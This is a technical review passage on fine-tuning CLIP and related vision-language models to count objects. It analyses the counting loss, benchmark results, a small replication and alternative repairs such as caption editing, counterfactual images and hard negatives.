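$L_{\text{CLIP}}$ is the ordinary contrastive loss over the whole batch, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the counting loss. $L_{\text{count}}$ covers only the $N$ pairs in the batch that come from the counting set. Let $v_k$ be the vector of picture $k$, $t_k$ the vector of its true caption and $t_k^{\text{CF}}$ the vector of its counterfactual caption. Then

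$$L_{\text{count}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{v_k\cdot t_k}}{e^{v_k\cdot t_k}+e^{v_k\cdot t_k^{\text{CF}}}}.$$

The fraction is the probability the model assigns to the true caption when the only alternative is the same caption with a wrong number.

This formula has no temperature in either version of the paper or in Mestha and colleagues' restatement, though the team's code may have used one. The table shows what difference a temperature would make for a picture of three dogs, using the invented similarities for Models A and B from the earlier example.

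| Model | "Three dogs" | "Six dogs" | Counting loss as printed | Counting loss with a temperature of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.271 | 0.262 | 0.689 | 0.341 |
| B | 0.290 | 0.258 | 0.677 | 0.040 |

As printed, the loss has no temperature and is nearly the same for both models, close to the 0.693 that random guessing would give. Training pushes the two similarities apart with nearly the same force in either model. A temperature of 0.01 makes the push about 58 times as strong for Model A but much weaker for Model B, which already separates the captions well.

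The effect of the loss on the vectors explains why it teaches number in particular. For a picture of three dogs with the counterfactual "six dogs", a training step moves the vector for "three dogs" towards the picture's vector $v_3$ and the vector for "six dogs" away from it. The difference $t_3-t_6$ therefore shifts in the direction of $v_3$. For a picture of six dogs with the counterfactual "three dogs", it shifts in the direction of $-v_6$. If both kinds of picture are equally common and equally hard for the model, the combined shift is proportional to

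$$v_3-v_6.$$

Whatever the two pictures share, such as dogs and grass, cancels out. The shift increases $(v_3-v_6)\cdot(t_3-t_6)$, which must be positive for the embedding to represent the difference between three and six. The picture vectors likewise shift along $t_3-t_6$. This is a simplification, because training changes the encoders' weights rather than each vector separately.

By the same calculation, unbalanced data is harmful. If pictures of three are $r$ times as common as pictures of six, the shift becomes $rv_3-v_6$, or $(v_3-v_6)+(r-1)v_3$. The extra term doesn't cancel and raises the score of "three dogs" for any picture of dogs.

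The team kept the counting loss separate from the ordinary loss, instead of adding the counterfactual captions to the ordinary batch, so that they could control the weight of the counterfactuals. The ordinary loss averages over all 32,768 pairs and both matching directions, while the counting loss averages over only the 1,024 counting pairs in the batch. With $\lambda=1$, the term that compares a picture's true caption with its counterfactual therefore has 64 times the weight of the term that matches the picture to its caption in the ordinary loss.

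### A hundred passes through the counting set

The preprint gives training settings that the published version leaves out. The team fine-tuned each model for 20,000 steps with batches of 32,768 pairs. One in 32 pairs came from the counting set and the rest from general web data. The learning rate started at 0.000005 and fell along a cosine curve. The weight $\lambda$ rose steadily to 1 over the first 10,000 steps.

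The model thus processed about 20 million counting examples, or roughly 100 passes through the 200,000 pairs. With that much repetition, it could memorise which number goes with which picture. When the team raised the share of counting examples in each batch to one in eight, or about 400 passes, the CountBench score fell to 70.19%, and at one in four it was 69.81%. The team attributes the drop to overfitting, where the model fits its training examples at the expense of new ones.

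### Five versions compared

The table gives CountBench results for five versions of CLIP ViT-B/32 and BASIC-S, with the mean deviation in brackets.

| Version | CLIP ViT-B/32 | BASIC-S |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.67% (1.53) | 17.97% (2.13) |
| Fine-tuned on general web data, ordinary loss | 32.94% (1.44) | 22.75% (2.02) |
| Checked counting data added, ordinary loss only | 44.26% (0.97) | 30.59% (1.29) |
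| Unchecked number captions added, with the counting loss | 49.81% (1.28) | 28.68% (1.87) |
| Checked counting data added, with the counting loss | 75.93% (0.49) | 69.02% (0.64) |

Extra training on general data hardly helps CLIP, so the large gain can't come from longer training or from Google's general web data. Adding captions with checked counts raises its score by 11.3 points even with the ordinary loss, which fits the view that ordinary captions contain too few correct counts. But the added captions also change what the ordinary loss has to distinguish. Each batch now includes 1,024 checked counting captions, compared with an estimated 557 counting captions in a batch of LAION-2B data, so near-duplicates should appear together more often. Large numbers are also far more common in the added captions than in ordinary web captions.

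The two versions with checked data give the cleanest comparison because they differ only in the counting loss. Adding this loss raises CLIP's score by 31.7 points, or 171 pictures, and BASIC-S's by 38.4 points. This is strong evidence that the ordinary loss does little to train a model to use number, even when captions state it correctly.

The counting loss also depends on good data. When it is used with unchecked captions, CLIP scores 26.1 points and BASIC-S 40.3 points lower than with the full method. The team blames wrong labels. If the "five" in a caption is a child's age, a counterfactual with a different number doesn't help the model learn to count. Imbalance may be another cause, because the team describes the unchecked set as all samples with a number word from "two" to "ten", which suggests that they didn't balance it. *SITUATE* (2026), a paper about a synthetic counting dataset,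 attributes the rise from about 50% to 76% to filtering and balancing together.

The mean deviations fit this explanation. CLIP is right more often with the counting loss and unchecked captions (49.81%) than with the ordinary loss and checked captions (44.26%), but its mean deviation is larger. Dividing each mean deviation by the share of wrong answers gives an average miss of 2.6 in the first case and 1.7 in the second. A model that often chose "two" or "three" for large groups would make larger misses, though wrong labels could also cause them.

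For BASIC-S, each part of the method helps little on its own. Compared with general fine-tuning, checked data adds 7.8 points and the counting loss with unchecked captions adds 5.9, but the full method adds 46.3. A low starting score evidently doesn't prevent the method from working, because BASIC-S was barely above chance before fine-tuning and finished within 7 points of CLIP.

Kamath and colleagues cite the team's work as evidence that the architecture of these models does not rule out counting. That seems right for numbers up to ten in clear pictures, because the fine-tuned CLIP's score more than doubled even though it still has to fit each picture into a single vector before comparing it with any caption.

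The comparison doesn't show where in the model the number was missing. Fine-tuning could have made the image encoder record number better, or it could have aligned the captions with a count that the image vectors already contained. Training only the text encoder with the counting loss would help separate the two. If the score still rose to about 76%, the original image vectors must already have held enough information about number. Another test would be to fit a linear probe to the image vectors before and after ordinary fine-tuning with this loss.

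### The price in other abilities

The team compared the fine-tuned models with CLIP fine-tuned on general data alone, using 11 standard image classification tests. Accuracy on ImageNet was slightly lower, at 64.06% instead of 64.97%. The largest drop was on EuroSAT, a test of classifying land types in satellite pictures, from 41.66% to 37.69%. Across the other ten tests, including ImageNet, the average change was almost exactly zero.

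Results with different weights for the counting loss suggest that the ImageNet cost is real and that the EuroSAT drop may be mostly chance.

| Weight of the counting loss ($\lambda$) | CountBench | ImageNet | EuroSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No counting data or counting loss | 32.94% | 64.97% | 41.66% |
| 0.1 | 69.44% | 64.50% | 39.48% |
| 1 | 75.93% | 64.06% | 37.69% |
| 5 | 73.15% | 63.84% | 39.93% |
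| 10 | 72.59% | 63.53% | 42.20% |

ImageNet accuracy falls steadily as the weight on counting rises, but only by 1.4 points in total. EuroSAT accuracy is lowest at a weight of 1 and recovers at higher weights, so the drop doesn't grow with the weight. For BASIC-S, EuroSAT accuracy is about the same without the counting method (45.82%) as with it (45.97%).

The table also shows that the counting gain doesn't depend on one particular weight, since the model scored at least 69% on CountBench at every weight. The difference between weights of 1 and 5 is 15 pictures, which could be chance. If the team chose the weight by its CountBench score, 75.93% is a slight overestimate.

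Classification tests can miss a different kind of damage. In *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*, Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) tested CLIP models that other groups had fine-tuned on hard negatives, such as captions with the wrong colour or relation. They gave each picture a true caption, a hard negative and a "hard positive", which was a reworded caption that was still true. For "cutting board next to pan", the hard negative was "cutting board far from pan" and the hard positive was "cutting board near pan".

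When the altered captions replaced a word or phrase, the model DAC-LLM ranked the original caption above the hard negative (an altered caption that is false) for 87.6% of the pictures. It ranked both the original and an altered caption that was still true above the hard negative for only 48.9%. The proposed explanation is that every small alteration in training made the caption false, so a model could succeed by detecting alterations without learning what they mean.

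This shortcut is less effective with the counting loss, because "six dogs playing in the yard" is as natural as "three dogs playing in the yard", and every number word appears in both true and counterfactual captions. The wording alone reveals the true caption mainly in set phrases such as "three little pigs", or through the remaining imbalance between numbers.

The model may still fail when a caption is reworded. Both the training captions and CountBench's spell out their numbers, so the score of 75.93% doesn't show whether the model also understands "3 dogs" or "a trio of dogs". The preprint's examples of failure include captions that combine a number with another quantity word, such as "couple". A counting test with hard positives (reworded captions that keep the same meaning) would show whether the model has learned what the quantities mean or only nine particular words.

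### Which words and patches affect the score

The team used relevancy maps to see which parts of a caption and picture contribute to their similarity. The method comes from *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2021), and it gives a score to each word piece and each image patch. Each encoder layer has several attention heads, and head $h$ has a matrix $A_h$ of attention weights. The method multiplies each weight by the gradient of the similarity with respect to that weight, which measures how much a small change in the weight would alter the similarity. It then sets negative products to zero and averages over the $H$ heads:

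$$\bar{A}=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\max\left(0,\nabla A_h\odot A_h\right),\qquad R\leftarrow R+\bar{A}R.$$

Here $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. The matrix $R$ starts as the identity matrix and accumulates relevance from layer to layer.

In the examples, fine-tuning raises the relevance score of the number word. The scores for each caption sum to 1. The score for "two" in "two ducks" rises from 0.23 in the original CLIP to 0.45 in the fine-tuned model, "four" in "four cards" rises from 0.30 to 0.43, and "three" in "three pumpkins" rises from 0.16 to 0.45. The original model's relevance map over the image mostly highlights one of the objects, while the fine-tuned model's map covers all of them.

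Another example is a picture of five stars and other objects. The fine-tuned model's map highlights the five stars for the text "five" but not for wrong numbers, while the original CLIP's map highlights every type of object. The team concludes that the fine-tuned model links number words to the right number of objects and doesn't rely on shortcuts.

That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. These are a few selected examples, and a model that judged number by total area or by layout would also need information from every star. The method also discards negative relevance before averaging, as *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023) notes, so a map can't show evidence against "four".

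A better test would remove one star and check whether the model's top-scoring number falls from five to four. Pang and colleagues similarly masked the features of individual stones in their Go-board model. Rearranging or enlarging the stars without changing their number should leave the answer unchanged.

### An image generator with the new text encoder

The team also trained two versions of Imagen, Google's text-to-image generator. One used text vectors from the original CLIP ViT-L/14, and the other used vectors from the fine-tuned version. Each generated 12 pictures per prompt, and the team counted the objects by hand.

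Nineteen prompts, with numbers from one to five, came from the counting part of DrawBench, a set of difficult prompts for image generators. The team made 90 more by combining each number from two to ten with each of ten object classes, such as "dog". The table groups these by number, and the figures for seven to ten are derived from the reported totals.

| Prompts | Pictures from each generator | Correct number, original text encoder | Correct number, fine-tuned text encoder |
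|---|---|---|---|
| DrawBench counting prompts | 228 | 24.12% | 40.35% |
| Two to six objects | 600 | 34.33% | 68.83% |
| Seven to ten objects | 480 | 2.1% | 26.9% |

The generator with the fine-tuned encoder also makes smaller counting errors. For prompts that specify ten objects, its images are off by an average of 3.47 objects, compared with 7.31 for the other generator.

Imagen uses only CLIP's text encoder, so the gain suggests that fine-tuning changed the caption vectors, not just the image vectors, and made the number of objects easier for a generator to use.

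The generators' training data may explain part of the gain. According to the preprint, 3% of each batch came from the counting set "while training our Imagen model". This could mean both generators or only the one with the fine-tuned encoder. If only that one was trained on the counting pictures, they could have improved it even with the original caption vectors.

Using the fine-tuned encoder did not noticeably harm picture quality. In a study that appears only in the published version, 52 people compared 20 pairs of pictures generated from ordinary captions, and 54.7% of their ratings favoured the generator with the fine-tuned encoder.

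### Has the model learned number?

A CountBench score of 75.93% means the model was right on 410 of the 540 pictures. Only 300 pictures show two to six objects, so it must have been right on at least 110 of the 240 that show seven to ten. That is about 46%, compared with 25% for guessing among those four numbers.

In those pictures, the model could also most easily rely on layout instead of number, because grids are common among them in both CountBench and the training set. Grids are less likely to explain the improvement for two to six objects. The fine-tuned ViT-L/14 beat the original on every number from two to ten, and the Imagen results also improved for small numbers.

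Because they share a filter, the training set and CountBench both favour clear pictures. The team reports no overlap between the two sets, but the CountBench score still measures only how well the model does on new pictures of the kind it trained on.

The team's searches of LAION-400M are a slightly harder test, because no detector had filtered those pictures. For phrases such as "a photo of six shirts", most of the fine-tuned model's top results had the right number. But top results tend to be the clearest matches in a large collection.

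When the fine-tuned CLIP is wrong on CountBench, it often misses by more than a slightly imprecise count would. Its wrong answers are off by 2.0 on average. A model that estimated number well would mostly confuse neighbouring numbers, such as seven and eight, and its errors would average little more than 1. Random wrong answers would be off by 3.3 on average.

There is also no evidence that the ability extends beyond ten. The counterfactual captions use only nine number words, so a model can satisfy the counting loss by learning nine categories of picture, without learning that eleven follows ten. The team didn't test larger numbers because they lacked suitable data. They suggest joining pictures with smaller numbers of objects, so that a picture of five dogs and one of seven would make a training example for "twelve". Joined photographs would also weaken the link between large numbers and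 flat product sheets.

Changing the pictures as well as the captions could weaken that link further. Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Visual Leap in CLIP Compositionality Reasoning through Generation of Counterfactual Sets*, create new training pictures by adding, modifying or removing elements. If one of nine buttons is removed and the rest stay in their grid, a model that links the grid with "nine" will mislabel the new picture. The counting loss in *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* doesn't compare original and edited pictures, because it changes only the caption.

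Controlled pictures such as those in SPEC and VisMin would test the fine-tuned model more strongly. Awal and colleagues found that gains from training on SPEC didn't carry over to CountBench, and gains from training on filtered web pictures might not carry over to controlled ones. Fu and colleagues' constant-area pictures would also show whether the model had learned to judge number by area. Outsiders can't easily run these tests, because the *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* project page has CountBench's image URLs and captions but not the fine-tuned models or their training data.

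## What do replications and other repairs add?

The rise from 31.67% to 75.93% in *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* comes from one team. A much smaller replication found no clear gain, but it was too small to cast doubt on the original result. Other groups have tried editing the caption vectors without any training, or training on altered pictures as well as altered captions. Each of these repairs changes a different part of the system, so they give new evidence about where information about number was missing.

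### A replication with 2,000 pictures

Mestha and colleagues applied a similar filter to 2 million images from LAION-400M, which left about 2,000 counting images. They kept the learning rate and the number of training steps but scaled down nearly everything else.

| | Original | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Counting pictures | about 200,000 | about 2,000 |
| Pictures for each number from seven to ten | about 1,500 to 7,000 | fewer than 20 |
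| Pairs in a batch | 32,768 | 5 |
| Counting pairs in a batch | 1,024 | 1 |
| Training steps | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Counting examples processed | about 20 million | about 20,000 |
| CountBench before training | 31.67% | 27.50% |
| CountBench after training | 75.93% | 28.88% at best |

All 11 trained versions finished training with scores between 19.25% and 26.92%, below the untrained model's score. When each version's best score during training is used instead, two beat the untrained model, one tied with it and eight were worse.

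The best score, 28.88%, is no evidence of improvement over the starting score of 27.50%. All the scores are consistent with a test set of 509 pictures, so 28.88% means 147 right answers and 27.50% means 140. Even if the two models had disagreed on only 20 pictures, a net gain of seven could easily be luck. The 28.88% is also the highest score among 11 versions, each measured at the point in training where it did best, and the paper describes no separate set of pictures for choosing that point. If training had only changed the scores at random, the highest of so many would still probably have beaten the starting score.

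The low scores don't refute the original either. The version closest to the original method ended at 22.59%, but it had learned "ten" from fewer than 20 pictures. Mestha and colleagues found that their models rarely chose the larger numbers, and they blame a lack of training data for those numbers. The small number of pictures matters more here than their small share, since "ten" also made up less than 1% of the original training set but still had about 1,500 different pictures.

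The tiny batch also weakens the ordinary contrastive loss, which in the original method preserves the model's other abilities while the counting loss changes how it handles number. With five pairs in a batch, the ordinary loss compares each image with only four wrong captions. If the true caption scores 0.15 higher than each of them, the loss at a temperature of 0.01 is about 0.000001, compared with 0.010 in a batch of 32,768. A loss that small does little to preserve the other abilities, so nearly all the training signal comes from one counting picture at a time.

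A fair replication would need far more pictures. LAION-400M alone couldn't supply them, because only about 100 of its pictures with "ten" in the caption passed the CountBench filter.

### All eight wrong numbers at once

Mestha and colleagues also changed the counting loss. The original compares the true caption with one counterfactual, whose number is random. Their version compares it with all eight wrong numbers from two to ten:

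$$L_{\text{count+}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{v_k\cdot t_k}}{e^{v_k\cdot t_k}+\sum_{n\neq c_k}e^{v_k\cdot t_k^{(n)}}}.$$

Here $c_k$ is the true number for picture $k$, and $t_k^{(n)}$ is the vector of its caption with the number changed to $n$. The fraction is the probability the model gives the true caption among all nine, so the model trains on the same choice that CountBench tests.

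When a model can't yet tell the nine captions apart, the original loss pushes one randomly chosen wrong caption away with a weight of ½. Each wrong caption has a one in eight chance of being chosen, so its average weight is 1/16. The new loss pushes all eight wrong captions away at every step with a weight of 1/9 each, almost twice that average. However, the text encoder must process nine captions for each counting picture instead of two.

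Three pairs of runs differ only in this loss. At the end of training, the version with all eight wrong numbers scored higher in every pair, by 0.8, 1.4 and 6.5 points. Its best score during training was higher in two of the three. This is mildly encouraging, but all three pairs also gave extra weight to rare numbers, so nobody has tested the new loss with the original's equal weights. Extra weight makes the model learn more from the same 20 pictures of ten objects, but it can't replace missing pictures.

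### Borrowing the number from "dogs"

Zhang, Chen and Lee edited the caption vectors without changing either encoder. They had noticed that CLIP counts some kinds of object better than others, and they tried to transfer its ability to count dogs or cats to the kinds it counts less well.

Let $t$ be the vector for "dogs" and $t_n$ the vector for "dogs" with the number $n$, as in "three dogs". The difference $t_n-t$ is what the number adds to the caption. Subtracting the part of it that lies along $t$ leaves the count direction:

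$$d_n=(t_n-t)-\frac{(t_n-t)\cdot t}{t\cdot t}\,t.$$

For another object, such as lions, let $u$ be the vector for "lions" and $u_n$ the vector with the number. The method removes from $d_n$ whatever lies along $u$ and adds the rest to the numbered caption:

$$\tilde u_n=u_n+d_n-\frac{d_n\cdot u}{u\cdot u}\,u.$$

"Three lions" thus gets the direction taken from "three dogs", and "four lions" gets the one taken from "four dogs". The picture's vector and the way it is compared with captions stay the same.

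For testing, the team collected web photographs of nine kinds of object (dogs, cats, lions, chairs, goats, cows, cherries, roses and boats), with ten photographs of each kind for each number from two to five. Rotations, flips and changes of colour or brightness turned each photograph into 11 versions, making 3,960 pictures. Only the 360 original photographs, 40 of each kind, are independent. The team also tested the method on CountBench, once with only the numbers two to five and once with all nine numbers in the benchmark.

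| Test | CLIP model | Original captions | "Dogs" direction added | "Cats" direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine objects, two to five (chance 25%) | ViT-B/32 | 46.89% | 52.40% | 49.42% |
| | ViT-B/16 | 50.33% | 56.02% | 55.08% |
| | ViT-L/14 | 60.86% | 64.29% | 64.44% |
| CountBench, two to five (chance 25%) | ViT-B/32 | 45.63% | 63.11% | 66.99% |
| | ViT-B/16 | 56.94% | 54.74% | 56.94% |
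| | ViT-L/14 | 62.14% | 62.75% | 65.05% |
| CountBench, two to ten (chance 11%) | ViT-B/32 | 21.03% | 22.56% | 27.18% |
| | ViT-B/16 | 29.46% | 29.86% | 30.66% |
| | ViT-L/14 | 22.56% | 28.21% | 30.00% |

The gain of 17.5 points for ViT-B/32 on the small numbers is striking for a method with no training. With all nine numbers, adding the "dogs" direction gains only 1.5 points, which is six pictures if the test set had 390, judging by the decimals. This makes sense, because the method needs a reference object that CLIP already counts well, and the team chose dogs and cats based on how well CLIP counted them from two to five. If CLIP's vector for "eight dogs" doesn't match pictures of eight dogs well, the method has nothing useful to transfer to "eight lions".

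There is some reason to doubt that knowledge about dogs helps the other objects. The vector for "three dogs" consists of a part along "dogs" plus $d_3$, so adding $d_3$ keeps the dogs part and exactly doubles the number part. This transfers nothing between objects, yet it raises ViT-B/32's accuracy on dogs from 58.86% to 72.95%, the largest gain for any object in that row. Enlarging the number part may likewise account for some of the improvement on the other eight objects, whose average rises from 45.4% to 49.8%. Adding the number direction derived from lions to the lions captions would show how much.

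With amplification, the other two models, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14, each lose just under 1 point on dogs, so their gains on other objects are better candidates for real transfer. But most of ViT-L/14's gain comes from goats, where accuracy rises from 44.77% to 72.27%. Its average across the seven objects other than dogs and goats rises only from 61.1% to 61.7%.

The team also tested the opposite task, finding pictures for a caption such as "three lions". They turned the similarities into probabilities and added up those for pictures with the right number. For ViT-B/32, this sum rose from 0.43 to 0.51. The sum can rise even if the ranking stays the same, because a stronger number part spreads the scores further apart and gives the top pictures a larger share of the probability.

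### Changing the picture too

In *CounterCurate*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2024) made counterfactual pictures to go with their counterfactual captions. They started from Flickr30k Entities, a collection of photographs in which people had drawn a box around each object mentioned in the captions. They counted the boxes to produce captions such as "there are three cats and four dogs".

If the objects don't overlap with anything, the method turns one dog into a cat. GLIGEN, an image generator that can fill a marked region to match a text, paints a cat into the dog's box, and the new caption has four cats and three dogs. The total stays at seven and the animals cover about the same area as before, so a model can't use either to tell which caption is right. More often the objects do overlap, and the method instead paints plants over one object and everything it touches, then lowers the numbers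 in the caption to match.

The training uses CLIP's ordinary loss, with each original pair and its altered pair in the same batch. Suppose the caption is "three dogs" and its closest rival is the altered picture, with four. If the rival has probability $p$, the caption's vector moves in proportion to

$$p\,(v_3-v_4).$$

The same yard appears in both pictures, so its effect cancels out. Altering only the captions achieves this only if the training set is balanced, while altering the pictures provides that balance within every pair.

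Traces of the editing don't cancel, though, because most of the altered captions have lower numbers than the originals, so a model could learn to connect painted-in plants with small numbers. That shortcut wouldn't help on unedited photographs, which *CounterCurate* uses in a test built from the question-answering dataset PointQA-LookTwice. Fine-tuning raised the score of an OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 on this test from 57.50% to 68.51%, where guessing gives 50%.

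The test is also weak because its wrong caption always states one more than the true number, so a model that always picks the smaller number would score 100% without using the image. Fine-tuning on captions with mostly small numbers could create that bias. The 11-point gain is therefore weaker evidence than it appears. Adding wrong captions that state one less than the true number would fix the test.

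### Fine-tuning on SPEC and VisMin

Peng and colleagues used the method behind their SPEC test to make training data as well. Their loss adds hard negatives in both directions. For a caption $T_i$ and its picture $I_i$, with $s$ for cosine similarity, the part that chooses between pictures is

$$-\log\frac{e^{s(I_i,T_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s(I_j,T_i)/\tau}+\sum_k e^{s(I_k^{\text{hn}},T_i)/\tau}},$$

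where the pictures $I_k^{\text{hn}}$ show the same scene with, for example, a different number of snowboards. They trained CLIP ViT-B/32 for 1,000 steps and mixed in ordinary LAION pairs. Its counting accuracy on SPEC rose from 25.1% to 55.6% for choosing a caption and from 23.2% to 57.8% for choosing a picture.

The training and test pictures come from the same procedure, so these gains could be partly specific to it. On EqBen's rendered and edited pictures, the group score rose from 10.1% to 11.7%, while fine-tuning without hard negatives reached 11.1%. Those scores combine all kinds of change, not only number.

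Awal and colleagues provide better evidence about transfer, because they fine-tuned the same CLIP ViT-L/14 on several groups' data and gave every version the same tests. Their own VisMin training set has 64,392 examples, of which 10,050 concern number. They left the loss unchanged and put each original pair in the same batch as its edited pair. They also trained a version of NegCLIP, an earlier method whose hard negatives are pictures that resemble the original and captions with rearranged words.

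| Training data | Size | VisMin counting, group score | CountBench | SPEC, all properties, picture to caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original CLIP) | – | 18.2% | 33.7% | 32.9% |
| NegCLIP | 118,000 | 42.3% | 40.0% | 37.7% |
| CounterCurate | 241,000 | 31.9% | 30.8% | 38.0% |
| SPEC | 637,000 | 32.4% | 32.1% | 87.0% |
| VisMin | 65,000 | 72.3% | 49.8% | 44.3% |

SPEC and VisMin training each helped most on the test built the same way as the training data. Some of VisMin's very large gain on its own test may come from a shortcut, because a model that learned to spot traces of erased objects could match the edited picture with the smaller number without counting.

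That can't explain VisMin's gain on CountBench, whose pictures were unedited. The CountBench scores are consistent with a test on 315 surviving pictures, so VisMin training raised the number of right answers from 106 to 157. Right answers fell by nine after CounterCurate training and by five after SPEC training, but these losses could be chance. Awal and colleagues trained one model on all of CounterCurate's data, including its examples about position and attributes, whereas the original project trained a separate model for counting, which might do better.

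VisMin did better than SPEC with a tenth of the data, possibly because its scenes are more natural and its captions more varied. But 49.8% is still far below the 75.93% that *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* reports for a smaller model, whose training pictures had passed the same filter as the test pictures. A close match between training and test pictures seems to matter at least as much as including counterfactual pictures in training.

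NegCLIP's result is unexpected because its method doesn't target number. One possible explanation is that its captions come from COCO, where true counts are much more common than in web captions. Another is that its batches contain similar pictures, so finding the right pair more often depends on details such as number. Fine-tuning on COCO with random batches would separate the two explanations.

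### What hard negatives cost

The SPEC experiments show the drawback of hard negatives. Peng and colleagues measured average accuracy both on nine general classification and retrieval tests and on SPEC.

| Fine-tuning of CLIP ViT-B/32 | SPEC, picture to caption | General tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.5% | 67.5% |
| Ordinary loss only | 32.2% | 69.4% |
| Hard negatives only | 64.3% | 62.4% |
| Both | 53.3% | 68.7% |

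Training on hard negatives alone lowers scores on the general tests by 5.1 points. Mixing in ordinary pairs prevents this drop but loses 11 of the 31 points gained on SPEC. Peng and colleagues point out that the model trained on both beats the original CLIP on the general tests. However, it scores 0.7 points lower on them than the model trained on the same ordinary pairs without hard negatives.

The newest of these studies, *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval* (2026), measures the trade-off against a baseline of plain fine-tuning. Kargi, Uselis and Oh found that adding a false detail to a correct description often raises its similarity to the picture. CLIP preferred the correct shorter description in only 34.0% of cases. They fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 on COCO in several ways, including with NegCLIP's rearranged captions.

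| Fine-tuning on COCO | Correct description preferred | Classification | Retrieval, two directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 43.8% | 62.0% | 71.7% and 56.7% |
| Rearranged captions added | 53.8% | 58.2% | 65.9% and 52.7% |
| Rearranged captions and altered phrases added | 76.4% | 59.9% | 71.7% and 56.8% |

Training with rearranged captions lowered retrieval by 5.8 points in one direction and 4.0 in the other, even though all three models had trained on the same photographs. This may be because a rearranged caption contains the same words as the true one, so pushing its vector away from the picture's may also push away what those words have in common with the picture.

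The altered phrases removed that loss. Kargi and colleagues had a language model split each caption into short phrases, such as "three dogs", and change one detail in each. The picture then has to match the true phrase better than the altered one. Some of the changes concern quantity, but the main results combine these with changes to object, colour and other details, so they don't show how much the method helps with number.

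A language model given only the caption can easily write an altered phrase that is also true of the picture. Another model checked 1,000 of the phrases against their pictures and classified 24.6% as true. Changing a number is less likely to cause this problem. If a picture shows exactly three dogs, as its caption says, "four dogs" and "six dogs" are both wrong.

Hard negatives can also teach a model to judge captions by their text alone. *CounterCurate* cites earlier work in which a text-only model could spot many false captions generated by rules because they read unnaturally. Captions with only the number changed mostly avoid this problem. Less is known about whether counting repairs harm general performance. Zhang, Cai and colleagues checked COCO retrieval only for their model trained on attributes, and its scores barely changed. Awal and colleagues report better COCO retrieval after VisMin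 training, but that training set includes COCO pictures.

### Where each repair finds the number

Repairs that leave part of the system unchanged are the most informative about where the number information was missing. The table lists comparisons in which little besides the repair differs. Each row uses its own test, so results can be compared only within a row.

| What changes | What stays the same | Counting score |
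|---|---|---|
| Number direction from "dogs" added to captions | both encoders | 45.6% to 63.1% |
| Real counting captions added (*CounterCurate*) | loss | 57.5% to 60.9% |
| Counterfactual pairs added as well | loss | 60.9% to 65.7% |
| Original and counterfactual put in the same batch | loss and training pairs | 65.7% to 68.5% |
| Counting loss added (*Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten*) | training data | 44.3% to 75.9% |
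| Idefics2 fine-tuned on VisMin | image encoder | 47.0% to 80.5% |

Editing the captions gives the most direct evidence about CLIP's shared space. The image vectors did not change, so those from ViT-B/32 must already have contained usable information about counts from two to five that could not be picked out with the original captions. The method does not show whether the vectors also distinguish seven objects from eight.

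In the three *CounterCurate* rows, putting each pair of near-duplicates in the same batch added 2.8 points with no new data. This fits the argument that number matters little when near-duplicates seldom share a batch, but the effect is modest, and the test's bias towards small numbers could explain part of it. The counting loss, which gives near-duplicates much more weight, had a far larger effect on a better test.

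Most of the trained repairs change both encoders at once, so we can't tell from their gains which one was at fault. Kargi and colleagues trained the encoders separately as well as together. For false details about objects and their attributes, training only the text encoder gave 74.4%, only the image encoder 72.0%, and both 73.6%. For false relations between objects, training either encoder alone gave about 50%, and training both gave 79.2%. If number behaves like an attribute, training either encoder alone might be enough.

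Idefics2 is a generative vision-language model, and fine-tuning changed only its language model and the layers connecting that to the image encoder. The encoder's features therefore already contained enough information to solve four in five of the VisMin counting items. The same training data also raised Idefics2's group score for position from 4.8% to 69.3%. After CLIP was trained on those examples, its score for number quadrupled, but its score for position stayed near 1%. A contrastive model can evidently learn number from suitable examples much more easily than left and right.
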